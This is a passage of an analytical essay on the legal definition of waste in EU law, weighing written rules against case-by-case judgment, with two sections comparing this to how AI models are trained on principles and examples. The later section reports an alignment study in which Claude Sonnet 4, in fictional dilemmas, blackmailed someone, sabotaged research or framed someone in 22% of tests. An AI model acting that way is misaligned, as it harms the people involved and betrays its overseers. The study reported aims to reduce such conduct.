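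Suppose a rule costs *F* to write and *r* to apply to each case, while judging a case under an existing standard costs *s*. For *n* cases, the rule costs *F* + *rn* and the standard costs *sn*, so the rule is cheaper when *n* is greater than *F* / (*s* − *r*). In an invented example, the studies and negotiations for a rule on one material cost €2 million, applying the rule costs €200 a case, and judging a case without it costs €5,000. The rule is then cheaper overall if there are at least 417 cases.

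| Number of cases | Total cost with the rule | Total cost with case-by-case judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | €2.01 million | €0.25 million |
| 417 | €2.083 million | €2.085 million |
| 20,000 | €6 million | €100 million |

This assumes that the rule and the judge are equally accurate. If the rule misclassifies an extra 2% of cases and each mistake costs €50,000, its errors add an average of €1,000 a case, and it pays for itself only from the 527th case onward. If it misclassifies an extra 10%, the errors add €5,000 a case. Applying the rule then costs more per case than a judgment, so it never pays for itself, however often the material comes up, because the number of mistakes grows with the number of cases.

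Only cases that arise while the rule is in force count towards *n*. EPA's transfer-based exclusion of 2008 lasted just over six years before the agency replaced it, and few facilities used it. An agency that keeps changing its rules has to repeat the work of writing them, and companies have less reason to learn them.

Kaplow adds a benefit that the table leaves out, which is that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out how it applies to what they are planning. A scrap merchant who knows the limit can remove more dirt before he ships a load, but he can't do that if he first learns from a judgment that the load was waste.

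### Which materials got criteria

The model predicts that the EU would write criteria for materials that many firms handle in similar loads, and leave rarer ones to individual decisions. This fits the record fairly well. Scrap iron, steel, aluminium, copper and crushed glass all have criteria. ARCO's LUWA-bottoms came from one manufacturer's process, and old telephone poles are rarely reused to support duckboards, as they were in Lapland, so a regulation for either would hardly have been worth the effort.

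The EU's current work on end-of-waste criteria fits this pattern too. Plastic came first among five categories that the Commission's research centre picked out, according to the recitals of the European Commission's (2026) draft regulation, published for comment. The plastic criteria would cover many cases, because they would also apply to foreign firms that want to sell recycled plastic in the EU as non-waste, as the European Commission's notification to trading partners, *G/TBT/N/EU/1229* (2026), confirms. EUWID's *EU end-of-waste criteria for textiles in fourth quarter* reports that textiles are to have two sets of criteria, one for preparing them for reuse and remanufacturing and the other for recycling.

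Frequency alone does not explain the order, though. Construction and demolition produce more waste by weight than any other activity in the EU, yet their rubble still has no EU criteria fifteen years after the scrap regulation. The model can explain this by the effort of writing a rule, since rubble varies from one building to the next. Rubble is also heavy and seldom travels far, so national criteria may be enough. Slurry is common as well, but its harm depends on the local river, so a single European limit would often be wrong.

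These explanations are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the costs involved, and a model with several unknown costs can be made to fit almost any result afterwards. Paper is harder for the model to explain, because it is common and widely traded, and the Commission had already drafted the criteria when the Parliament blocked them. Disagreement could be counted as another cost of writing the rule, but unlike the others, it grows with the amount of material the rule would affect, because more people have a reason to fight over the rule. Frequency therefore seems to be a better predictor of which materials the Commission proposes rules for than of which rules become law.

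### Rules that miss their purpose

A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive if it omits cases within it. A load of scrap with 2.5% clean earth remains waste even if a steelworks wants it and would handle it safely, so the rule is over-inclusive. It can also be under-inclusive, because a blend of plastics could pass the 1.9% limit and be released from control although few factories can use it.

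The plastics draft may also control too much by leaving out some recycling technologies. Plastics Europe wants a "level playing field" for all of them. Its members have a commercial interest in wider criteria, but the merit of the objection does not depend on who makes it. If two processes yield equally clean plastic for the same use, the risk of dumping does not justify treating only one of the products as waste.

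Kaplow separates this problem from the choice between rules and standards. That choice is about whether a law gets its content before or after people act, not how complex the law is. Legislators can write a complex rule that fits its purpose closely, and a hurried official can apply a standard crudely. The exception for solid alloys in the waste catalogue shows how an extra condition can correct a simple rule. But somebody has to write and check each extra condition, so greater accuracy raises both *F* and *r*.

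Extra conditions help more with accidental mismatches than with deliberate ones. People create deliberate mismatches through strategic relabelling, changing a material's description, its paperwork or the material itself just enough to put it in the category they prefer. Examples include the token price that worried the Commission and sham recycling in the United States.

Relabelling weakens the evidence on which a rule depends. Suppose a factory district produces 1,000 loads of residue a year. Buyers pay for 800 of them and use 780, so a price is a good sign of real use. Legislators then decide that any residue with a price is a product. The holders of 150 unsold loads respond by selling each one for a euro to someone who dumps it. Now 950 loads have a price but still only 780 are used, so the share of priced loads that are used has fallen from about 98% to 82%. The price was a good sign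 partly because legal status didn't depend on it, an effect economists call Goodhart's law.

A drafter can respond by choosing conditions that are hard to fake. A farmer can arrange a token price for his slurry with one telephone call, but without real customers he would find it harder to produce firm contracts for identified plots and enough sound tanks. The rule in *Brady* is therefore harder to evade than a rule about price. However, honest farmers must meet the same conditions, and those who cannot afford the tanks will lose a lawful outlet.

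### Revising the rules

Defenders of written rules can admit all these failures and reply that legislators learn from them, adding exceptions when a rule catches too much and closing gaps that people find. This has happened in waste law. After *Van de Walle* brought contaminated soil within the definition, the 2008 directive excluded soil still in the ground. Legislators have amended the conditions for end-of-waste status, and the Commission has brought the waste catalogue into line with newer chemicals law.

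The reply is strongest where a failure is easy to recognise and undisputed. If inspectors find that recyclers are passing off contamination as an intended blend, the Commission can redefine foreign material. However, a trader can change an invoice in an afternoon, and the Commission may need years to change the definition, as the delays to the plastics criteria suggest.

Revising the rules also cannot settle what counts as a failure. EPA came to see its 2008 exclusion for recyclers as a mistake, while industry thought the tighter 2015 version was the mistake. Choosing between them means deciding how much risk of dumping to accept in return for more recycling. Revision may bring rules closer to their aim when the aim is fixed, but here it changed with the administration.

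European legislators could have dropped the open-ended verb from the definition of waste in 1991 or 2008, but both times they chose "discards". A better drafter might have managed without such a verb. Still, fifty years of experience support written rules for common materials with agreed uses, and provide little evidence that such rules could replace the general definition.

### Written principles for AI models

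Developers of AI models face a similar problem when they write principles for a model in ordinary language. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using such principles. A model also judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and the developers use those judgments for further training. If a principle is ambiguous, the judgments may be inconsistent, and the model may learn inconsistent behaviour from them.

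*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measures this ambiguity and tries two remedies from American law. The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and asked five openly available models whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. They measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of models that give a particular answer. With yes-or-no answers and base-2 logarithms, a unanimous verdict scores 0, a four-to-one split about 0.72 and a three-to-two split about 0.97.

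For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85%. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones might agree more often.

The first remedy kept the rules unchanged and told the judges how to read them. The researchers wrote twelve instructions based on the principles courts use to interpret statutes, such as reading a text narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. They tested these on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules with the most disagreement. Judges without any instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five. Many of the instructions helped with a rule about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

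The other remedy was to redraft the rules. One model acted as all the judges, following each of the twelve instructions in turn, while a smaller model proposed new wordings and kept those that reduced disagreement. One version of the method also penalized wordings that strayed far from the original text. The researchers then tested the best wordings on 5,000 conversations not used in the redrafting.

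| Subject of the rule | Average disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and association | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These reductions are large, but they show agreement between different readings by one model, which is a weaker result than agreement between different models. The change in wording probably explains much of the improvement. The original rule on torture required a response to "discourage and oppose" it, while the new one only forbids promoting or condoning it. Most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A cake recipe, for example, clearly does not promote torture, but a reader could argue about whether it opposes it. The new rule also demands less, since a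 model that stays silent when it ought to object now complies.

Most of the seven people who checked the selected wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended. If a rule classified every production residue as waste, inspectors would never disagree, but they would all be wrong about the sawmill's sawdust. To find out whether a clearer rule is also better, somebody has to decide a set of cases without the rule and compare the results.

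## Can the boundary be learned from decided cases?

Carnwath thought the search for logical coherence in the Court of Justice's judgments on waste was probably doomed, yet he had no doubt that Niselli's scrap was waste. People often classify things confidently without being able to say how. They learn a word such as "chair" from examples and apply it to chairs they have never seen. Lawyers may learn "waste" in the same way. If so, someone who studies enough decided cases can judge the next one correctly, even if nobody can state the rule.

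The boundary can be learned from decided cases only if experienced judges agree about most cases and their agreement depends on facts that the learner can find out. The failure of the sixteen waste categories does not rule this out, since a learner may pick up distinctions that no drafter managed to write down.

### Reasoning from one case to the next

In *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning*, Levi (1949) described how lawyers learn from decided cases and called it reasoning by example. A judge notices a similarity between a decided case and a new one, states the rule that the decided case contains, and applies that rule to the new case.

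Advocate General Kokott's opinion on the Dutch kettles can be read this way. Under the rule from the case of Shell's diesel, returning defective goods under a contract is not discarding them, so a customer who takes a kettle back is not discarding it. The rule does not settle the retailer's position, because Shell knew what was wrong with its diesel, while a retailer does not know whether a returned kettle works.

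Levi considered the finding of similarity or difference the key step. A later judge does not have to accept an earlier judge's statement of the rule, and may ignore facts that the earlier judge thought important. The rules therefore change as judges apply them, which Levi called a "moving classification system". He admitted that this was imperfect as reasoning, because no fixed rule determines in advance which similarities count. *Legal Reason* (2005) disputes that criticism, arguing that analogy is a valid form of reasoning that everyone uses in daily life. Theorists also disagree about whether precedent works by analogy or by rules. *AARM Wrestling* compares a model of each and concludes that the better one depends on the theorist's aim.

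The European Commission gives many examples in its guidance on waste, but warns that none should take precedence over a real case, because different circumstances may lead to a different result.

### Ten cases in a table

The table below reduces ten judgments of the Court of Justice to five yes-or-no features. A material has resale value if someone would buy it as it is. Its use is certain if someone has committed to using it or clearly will use it.

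| Material | Case | Residue | Resale value | Needs processing | Use certain | Hazardous | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover quarry stone | *Palin Granit* (2002) | Yes | No | No | No | No | Waste |
| Rock for filling a mine | *AvestaPolarit* (2003) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Not waste |
| Petroleum coke | *Saetti* (2004) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not waste |
| Scrap for steelmaking | *Niselli* (2004) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Waste |
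| Leaked petrol | *Van de Walle* (2004) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Waste |
| Escaped sewage | *Thames Water* (2007) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Waste |
| Oil washed ashore | *Mesquer* (2008) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Waste |
| Pig slurry under contract | *Brady* (2013) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not waste |
| Returned diesel | *Shell* (2013) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not waste |
| Unopened appliances | *Tronex* (2019) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not waste |

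A learner might first guess that things without resale value are waste. This rule gets eight of the ten cases right but misclassifies the mine's rock as waste and the scrap as a product. A rule based on processing and a rule based on certainty of use each get one case wrong, and a combination of the two fits all ten.

A good fit to known cases proves little, so the rules should also be tried on a case that played no part in choosing them. One such case concerned sludge from the Austrian paper mill, a hazardous residue that needed no further processing and that the mill was certain to burn. The sludge had no resale value in the table's sense, because the mill used it itself. The Court concluded that it was waste, subject to the Austrian court's checks.

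| Rule | Errors in the ten cases | Answer for the sludge |
|---|---|---|
| Waste if it has no resale value | 2 (mine rock, scrap) | Waste (right) |
| Waste if it needs processing | 1 (quarry stone) | Not waste (wrong) |
| Waste unless its use is certain | 1 (scrap) | Not waste (wrong) |
| Waste if it needs processing or its use is uncertain | 0 | Not waste (wrong) |

Of the four rules, the one that fits all ten cases gets the eleventh wrong, while the one that fits them worst gets it right. That success looks like luck, since the Court did not base its decision on the lack of a buyer.

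This is only an illustration, because ten cases are far too few to support a conclusion about any rule. Filling in the table also requires judgment. For example, Shell planned to blend its diesel before reselling it, and if blending counts as processing, the combined rule no longer fits every case. Similarly, the coke is a residue if refining yields it automatically, but an ordinary product if the refinery chose to make it. Several outcomes are also conditional. Brady's slurry was not waste if he had firm contracts for identified plots, and the Court left the Irish judges to decide whether he did.

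Certainty of use is the most doubtful column. The person filling it in already knows how the Court decided, and the Court often expressed its decision by saying whether further use was certain. The column may therefore predict the outcome because it partly restates the outcome. With a new heap of stone, a learner would have to decide whether its use was certain before any court had ruled.

### Only some disputes reach a court

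Most waste never causes a lawsuit, and the disputes that do are unlikely to be typical. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, built a model of why some civil disputes go to trial and others settle. As Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain it, every dispute is a point on a line, and the plaintiff wins if the point lies on the far side of the legal standard. Both parties know the standard, but each estimates the position of their own case with some error. They go to trial if

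*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*) / *J*,

where *P*ₚ and *P*_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, *C* is what a trial would cost them together, *S* is what settling would cost them, and *J* is the sum at stake. If a trial costs €20,000 more than settling and the parties are fighting over €100,000, their estimates must differ by more than 20 percentage points.

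Such a large difference is most likely when a case is close to the standard. Suppose the plaintiff thinks her case is exactly at the standard, and the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation lower. She puts her chance of winning at 50% and he puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 points, so they go to trial. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, the chances would be about 2% and 0.1%, a gap of about two points, and they would settle. Because cases far from the standard tend to settle this way, courts see mostly close ones.

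Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials. Klerman and Lee report only modest support for this prediction, but they report a large body of evidence that litigated disputes are not a random sample.

Waste cases are often prosecutions or challenges to an official decision, so the bargaining in the model does not describe them exactly. But the way cases reach the European Court of Justice has a similar effect. Lavrysen explains that a national court need not refer a question there if the answer is clear or earlier judgments have settled it. His own court, Belgium's constitutional court, had applied European waste law in five rulings without referring a question in any of them. He still considered the referred cases representative of the circumstances in which national courts meet waste law. They may be, but they are probably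 harder than the cases that were not referred.

The table shows how this could mislead a learner. Only one of its four residues was waste, compared with four of the six other materials. A learner relying on these cases would conclude that being a residue counts against being waste, the opposite of what the Court held in *ARCO Chemie*. The ten cases are hand-picked, but the same distortion could arise in a complete collection. A factory usually pays somebody to take away a worthless residue, and goes to court when it has a use for the residue and an arguable case.

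Selection may distort the record without making it useless. In *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, Klerman and Lee (2014) argue that selection effects are only partial, so researchers may still be able to infer something about the law from how often plaintiffs win. Gelbach (2016) calls their position unduly optimistic. Klerman and Lee went further with Eric Helland in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018). They found that settlements and court awards in New York data had remarkably similar distributions, which could mean that selection effects are small or absent. But they also showed that standard models with selection can explain the same data.

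A better reply is that a learner needs the close cases most. Easy examples, such as potato peelings in a dustbin, do not require a court ruling, and a learner can collect thousands of them from daily practice. Adding them to the judgments would correct the impression that residues are seldom waste. It would not make the close cases more reliable, and another competent judge might have decided those differently.

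### Facts that nobody recorded

Whether something is waste depends on the holder's situation as well as on the object, so a learner who saw only the contents of drums could not tell which of the factory's two drums of solvent was waste, however many examples it studied.

A learner can record the situation as well as the material. Two of the table's columns, resale value and certainty of use, already do this because they depend on the people around the material. A fuller record could include contracts, storage times and who pays whom. People and modern machine-learning systems can also read whole judgments instead of relying on a few columns.

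This answers the example of the drums, but a judgment contains only the facts that somebody thought worth mentioning. Levi's account implies that a later judge may care about a fact that an earlier one left out. The paper mill's sludge is a small example. The decisive fact was that it came partly from municipal waste water, which households had already discarded, and the table has no column for that. A learner can add one now, but had no reason to until the rule failed.

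### When the label changes

The 2011 regulation superseded *Niselli* for scrap that meets the regulation's criteria. Such scrap can now be a product before it reaches the furnace, so the same features lead to a different classification.

Changing that one label in the table changes which rule fits best. Certainty of use alone now fits all ten cases, while the combined rule, which fit all ten before, gets the scrap wrong. The 2008 directive also changed the status of contaminated soil still in the ground, by excluding it. A learner who gave every case equal weight would learn a mixture of laws, some no longer in force.

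The obvious remedy is to date the cases, remove those that later legislation has superseded and relearn the boundary from the rest. This fits Levi's view that legal categories have to stay ambiguous because new situations arise and people's wants change. He described how a concept takes shape through comparison, stays more or less fixed for a time and then breaks down.

Removing old cases works well when legislators announce the change, but less well when judges shift the law gradually. Between 2002 and 2013 the Court of Justice stopped requiring a producer to use a by-product himself, but there was no single date on which the earlier cases became misleading. During such a change, a learner would have trouble telling whether a surprising judgment was an exception or the start of a new rule. Each removal also leaves fewer cases to learn from, and on many materials the Court has decided only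 one or two.

### Too many rules fit

Even if the law never changed and the record were complete, the cases would not narrow the possible rules to one. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and a rule has to give an answer for each. The ten cases cover only eight combinations, because the petrol, the sewage and the oil on the beach all have the same features. The other 24 are undecided, so 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 different rules fit all ten cases. Adding the sludge case settles one more combination and halves the number to 8,388,608.

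Most of these rules are absurd, and any sensible learner would prefer a simple one. But simplicity often leaves more than one candidate. Two short additions to the combined rule would give the right answer for the sludge:

- A material is also waste if it is hazardous and has no resale value.

- A material is also waste if it comes from something that people have already discarded.

Both rules fit all eleven cases. Suppose a chemical plant burns its own toxic residue in its boiler without treating it first. The residue is certain to be used, nobody would buy it, and nobody has discarded it before. It is waste under the rule about hazard but not under the rule about origin.

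The learner's best reply is that judgments contain reasons as well as outcomes, and reading the reasons can rule out many patterns that the outcomes leave open. For example, the Court reached its conclusion about the sludge by reasoning from the waste water, which favours the rule about origin. This reply is strong when the reasons are clear, but in *ARCO Chemie* they were not, and Carnwath still found one passage a mystery after many readings.

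### Is there a pattern to learn?

The learner's replies all assume that waste cases have something in common that a learner can detect. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this is true of value words such as "cruel". In 1981 John McDowell gave a reason for doubt, which Väyrynen quotes and examines in *Shapelessness in Context*. McDowell accepted that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way. But he denied that cruel acts must therefore share a feature that can be described without the idea of cruelty. However many cruel acts someone describes in neutral terms, there "may be no way" of using such terms to group just those acts together.

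If McDowell is right, someone who memorised the whole list without grasping what is bad about cruelty could still be unable to classify the next act, while someone who understood cruelty could do it easily. Philosophers call such a category "shapeless". Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who thinks description and evaluation cannot be separated in words like "cruel" has to accept that the categories these words name are shapeless.

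Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, reply that nobody could learn a concept that had no pattern. They point out that moral judgments depend heavily on descriptive facts. We may think an act wrong because it broke a promise, then right on learning that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again on learning that many more people died as a result. People learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and apply it to new cases, so they must have picked up something that the examples share. Since the word applies to acts because of what the acts are like, the shared pattern must be in the acts, even if it is too complicated for anyone to write down.

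Defenders of McDowell can answer that people do learn to recognise something, namely cruelty itself. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, finds the argument against shapelessness uncompelling and considers the idea still tenable. Neither side has proved its case, and Väyrynen notes that McDowell gave no positive argument that evaluative categories are shapeless and claimed only that nothing rules it out.

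Väyrynen also argues that shapelessness, if it exists, has little to do with values. The physical states behind pain, for example, may have nothing in common across creatures except the role they play. "Waste" could be like this. Leaked petrol, quarry stone and a broken kettle differ chemically, but their holders may have little reason to look after any of them. One can describe this pattern without approving or disapproving of anything, although seeing it takes some knowledge of people.

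This makes the ordinary cases look learnable. The disputed ones are harder, because the argument from learning depends on people applying the word to new cases in much the same way. A judge who worries most about dumping and one who worries most about recycling may each follow a consistent pattern. Someone who learns from both judges' decisions without knowing which judge made each one will learn a mixture of the two patterns that neither judge would accept.

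### Training AI models on cases and reasons

Developers who want AI models to follow human values also have to choose between rules and examples. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo compares a judge's precedents with a model's training data. Both guide the next decision but may support several answers to it. A judge then chooses between those answers by considering justice, policy or principle, and developers need a way to make a model choose well too.

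Caputo describes one method that borrows directly from case law. Researchers at the University of Washington collected legal questions from an online forum and asked legal experts to compare possible AI responses. The experts explained which facts affected their preferences, such as the user's location or whether vulnerable people were involved. A language model then wrote versions of each question with those facts changed, and members of the public judged the responses. The resulting collection of cases shows which differences matter. When Caputo wrote, nobody had yet used it to train a model.

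Caputo, who has since begun working with that team, does not think cases are enough by themselves, because something outside them has to determine which similarities count. Rules take their content from examples, and examples become useful once a rule picks out the relevant facts. Caputo therefore proposes that AI systems draft rules together with cases that illustrate them, and that people respond to both.

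In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether training examples work better when they include reasons. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did something of this kind in 22% of the tests. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different sets of written examples. They measured the size of each set in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

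| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The first set of examples showed the AI always behaving well in situations very similar to the test, but training on them helped only slightly. To get answers with more reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to think carefully and act openly, then deleted those instructions before training. The advice set was the most efficient, although its examples were unlike the test because the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The model trained on it also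 did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test can hide a problem, because it improves the score but may not improve behaviour elsewhere.

The quality of the answers seems to have mattered more than the advice format. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%. But the rewriting could change the advice as well as the explanation, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of giving reasons. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and their tests cover a limited range of situations.

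Hardly anyone disputes that blackmail is wrong, so the researchers in the experiment could also tell good answers from bad ones and choose reasons that supported the good ones. In a disputed waste case, the reasons would reflect one side's view of what the law is for. A learner taught with Carnwath's reasons would release clean recovered oil from waste controls once it could replace ordinary fuel, while one taught with the Environment Agency's reasons would keep the controls until the oil had been burned.

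## Does the boundary have to be left to case-by-case judgment?

Two learners who rank recycling and control differently would disagree about recycled oil even if both had read every judgment on waste. Neither more cases nor better drafting would tell them which ranking is right, so perhaps somebody has to decide it afresh each time. As an argument:

1. Waste law serves several purposes, and they sometimes conflict.

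2. Which purpose should prevail depends on the facts.

3. A test fixed in advance has to rank the purposes before anyone knows those facts.

Conclusion: No such test gives acceptable answers in every case, so somebody has to judge.

The conflict in the first premise goes back to the 1975 directive, which was meant both to control discarded material and to get it used again. Manure is an example that supports the second premise. If a field is short of nutrients and the river beside it is clean, there is little reason to hinder a farmer who wants to spread manure. The case for control is much stronger in Herefordshire, where phosphate was already harming the river.

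The third premise is too strong, because a rule can include conditions. Legislators could allow spreading if the phosphate in the river is below some limit. The ranking would then change with the facts, but everybody would know beforehand how it would change. The argument works only if the relevant facts are too varied, or their effects too irregular, for anyone to list. The philosophers W. B. Gallie and Jonathan Dancy each gave a reason to think that some concepts are like this.

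### Contested, vague or confused

A word can have an uncertain boundary even when everyone agrees about its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* gives the example of bald tyres. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber cannot make it bald. But that reasoning, repeated often enough, implies that no tyre ever goes bald. Legislators can deal with this vagueness by setting a minimum tread depth.

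"Waste" is vague too. Nobody can name the day when stored rock becomes waste, as the Finnish mine manager complained. A time limit would solve that problem, but it would not settle whether waste law should cover harmless rock, which is a disagreement about what the law is for.

Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) argues that disputes over words such as "art" and "democracy" never end, although both sides have respectable arguments. Gallie imagined a bowling game without points or judges. Each team has its own style, and its supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. One group of supporters cares most about speed and another about direction. They are still disagreeing about the same game, because all the teams learned it by imitating the same original players, whose bowling had both qualities.

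Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. The first four are preconditions, and the fifth defines this kind of concept. He added the last two to distinguish a contested concept from one that is merely confused.

| Gallie's condition | Does "waste" meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The word credits some valued achievement | No. It marks something that its holder is getting rid of |
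| 2. The achievement has several parts | Only loosely. Origin, use and risk all bear on whether something is waste, but they are not parts of an achievement |
| 3. People can rank the parts differently | Yes, if the parts are origin, use and risk |
| 4. Changing circumstances can alter it in ways nobody can predict | Yes. New uses and recycling methods keep changing what people discard |
| 5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and defends its own use against theirs | Yes. Companies and agencies do this in court |
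| 6. The concept derives from an original example whose authority all sides accept | Doubtful. They accept the directive's text, but that is a definition and not an example to imitate |
| 7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the example achieved | Doubtful. Litigation refined the law on by-products, but nobody can say whether it did so better than legislation would have |

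So waste is contested only in the loose sense that people disagree about what the category is for. It is not essentially contested in Gallie's sense. "Recovery" comes closer because, unlike waste, it names an achievement. When the European Parliament blocked the criteria for paper, it was in effect denying that sorting achieved enough to count as recovery.

The concept of waste might instead be confused, with one word covering two ideas that lawmakers only need to separate. European legislators tried this by separating disposal from recovery in 1991 and giving by-products and end-of-waste status their own tests in 2008. This settled some disputes, such as whether a buyer who wants a recovered material must be "discarding" it. Others continued under the new categories, which suggests that confusion was only part of the problem.

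However, if the concept of waste is contested, that also counts against leaving it to judges. Gallie thought that no general principle could decide between his teams. A judge choosing between recycling and control has no such principle either, and the losing side has no more reason to agree with the answer than if a rule had given it. The judge can end the lawsuit, which matters a good deal to the parties, but the disagreement about purpose continues.

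### Reasons that change sides

Dancy's argument is about reasons. Many people think of a moral principle as a statement of what a feature contributes to a verdict. On this view, breaking a promise always counts against an action, even if kind intentions may make the action better (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism*). The indicators in *ARCO Chemie* look much like this, since being a residue counts towards being waste but other facts may outweigh it.

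Dancy denies that a feature must count the same way in every case. According to his holism, a feature that favours a verdict in one case may be irrelevant in another, or may even count against that verdict (Dancy 2004, cited in Donnan 2008). He also defends particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on having a suitable supply of principles.

Processing seems to work this way in waste law. If a metal company has to remove contaminants from a residue before using it, the need for processing is a reason to call the residue waste. But when Icopower heavily processed its material to make fuel pellets, the processing was a reason to say that the pellets were no longer waste. An official who learned from the residue that processing makes something more likely to be waste would misclassify the pellets.

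Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate. This objection fits the waste example well. Processing that somebody still has to do counts towards classifying a material as waste, because they may never do it. Processing that somebody has already paid for counts against it, because they now have something to sell. In both cases, the underlying reason is the risk that nobody will put the material to proper use, and that risk always counts towards classifying it as waste. An official who sees this can write a rule that treats past and future processing differently.

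Crisp's objection probably works for most of the indicators, but it doesn't settle how to weigh them against each other. Even if a higher risk of dumping always favours control and a better prospect of re-use always favours release, somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept for how much re-use. Legislators could fix that trade-off in advance if they agreed on it. The stronger argument for case-by-case judgment therefore rests on their disagreement about weights, much more than on indicators that favour control in some cases and release in others.

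### Criminal liability

This uncertainty is hardest to defend when it can lead to a conviction. British law once made it an offence to use a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres on a road. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not consider the coop a vehicle. In *Garner v Burr* (1951) the appeal court overruled them because Parliament had wanted to protect road surfaces, which the iron wheels could damage.

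The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the case as a tension between two principles. Courts should give effect to a statute's purpose, but should read it as creating a crime only if it does so unequivocally. The two principles conflict more sharply in waste law, because the Court of Justice instructs judges not to interpret "waste" narrowly, which rules out the reading that a haulier on trial needs.

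Advocate General Kokott's proposal about the returned kettles offers a partial solution. She would have classified untested returns as waste but postponed punishment on that basis until the law was clear. This approach lets a court interpret "waste" widely when deciding how someone must handle the goods, while being more cautious about convicting a person who misjudged them. The solution is only partial because the exporter must still bear the expense of treating the goods as waste.

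Some lawyers would find the worry exaggerated. Anesa (2014), who takes examples from an EU directive on environmental assessments, treats vagueness as inherent in legal language and not as a threat to the rule of law. Traffic law sets a precise speed limit but also prohibits careless driving, because people can drive badly in too many ways for one measurement to cover.

The comparison with driving supports case-by-case judgment less than it first appears, because a driver can usually tell that he is being careless, and the law is meant to prevent carelessness. An exporter who packs every kettle carefully and has a buyer waiting may still not know that a court will call the load waste, so his only mistake may be about the classification.

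### Twenty-seven member states

Different authorities may also give different answers. In 2007 the European Commission warned that these differences treat companies unequally and create obstacles to trade within the EU. It thought that interpreting waste too broadly imposes unnecessary costs and makes useful materials less attractive to buyers, while interpreting it too narrowly risks environmental damage.

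The same fly ash can rightly be waste at one power station and a by-product at another, so different results are not always a fault. The Commission complained about different answers on similar facts.

Even fairly reliable authorities will produce such differences. If each of the 27 national authorities independently classifies a borderline product correctly 95% of the time, all 27 will be right in only about 25% of cases (0.95²⁷). At 99% reliability, the figure is about 76%. Real authorities read the same judgments and guidance, so they should agree more often than this, but they may also share mistakes.

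The shipment rules make these differences a bigger problem for recyclers. If the sending and receiving countries disagree about whether a load is waste, both must treat it as waste, so the stricter authority prevails. This protects the receiving country from dumping, but it also means that a genuine product crosses the border as a product only if both authorities call it one. If each authority is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, that happens about 90% of the time.

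The European Commission took up the problem again in July 2025 in its *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment*, which prepares the Circular Economy Act. It blames differing national interpretations for splitting up the single market, making it costly to turn waste into raw materials, and preventing economies of scale. It adds that regional authorities sometimes contribute to the problem and that closer coordination between countries has not been enough. The Commission planned to adopt the Act by the end of 2026, and WindEurope's *Europe’s circular Economy Act should build on wind industry’s best practices* (2026) still called it "upcoming" on 24 November.

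This could delay investment. A recycling plant might need to sell 50,000 tonnes a year to break even, in a country whose factories will buy only 30,000. It would have to export the other 20,000. If the neighbouring country might classify that material as waste, a bank has good reason to wait until the question is settled before lending, even if the plant would probably win.

The Commission does not estimate how much investment is lost this way. Its main figure is the circularity rate, the share of the EU's material use that comes from recycled waste, which rose only from 10.7% in 2010 to 11.8% in 2023. This rate reveals little about the cost of differing judgments, because the Commission also blames the slow progress on prices that ignore environmental benefits, buyers' lack of information, the risk of fraud, and material that escapes collection. The EU introduced common criteria for scrap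 metal and glass during the same years, but they cover only a few materials, so the small rise does not show that common rules are useless.

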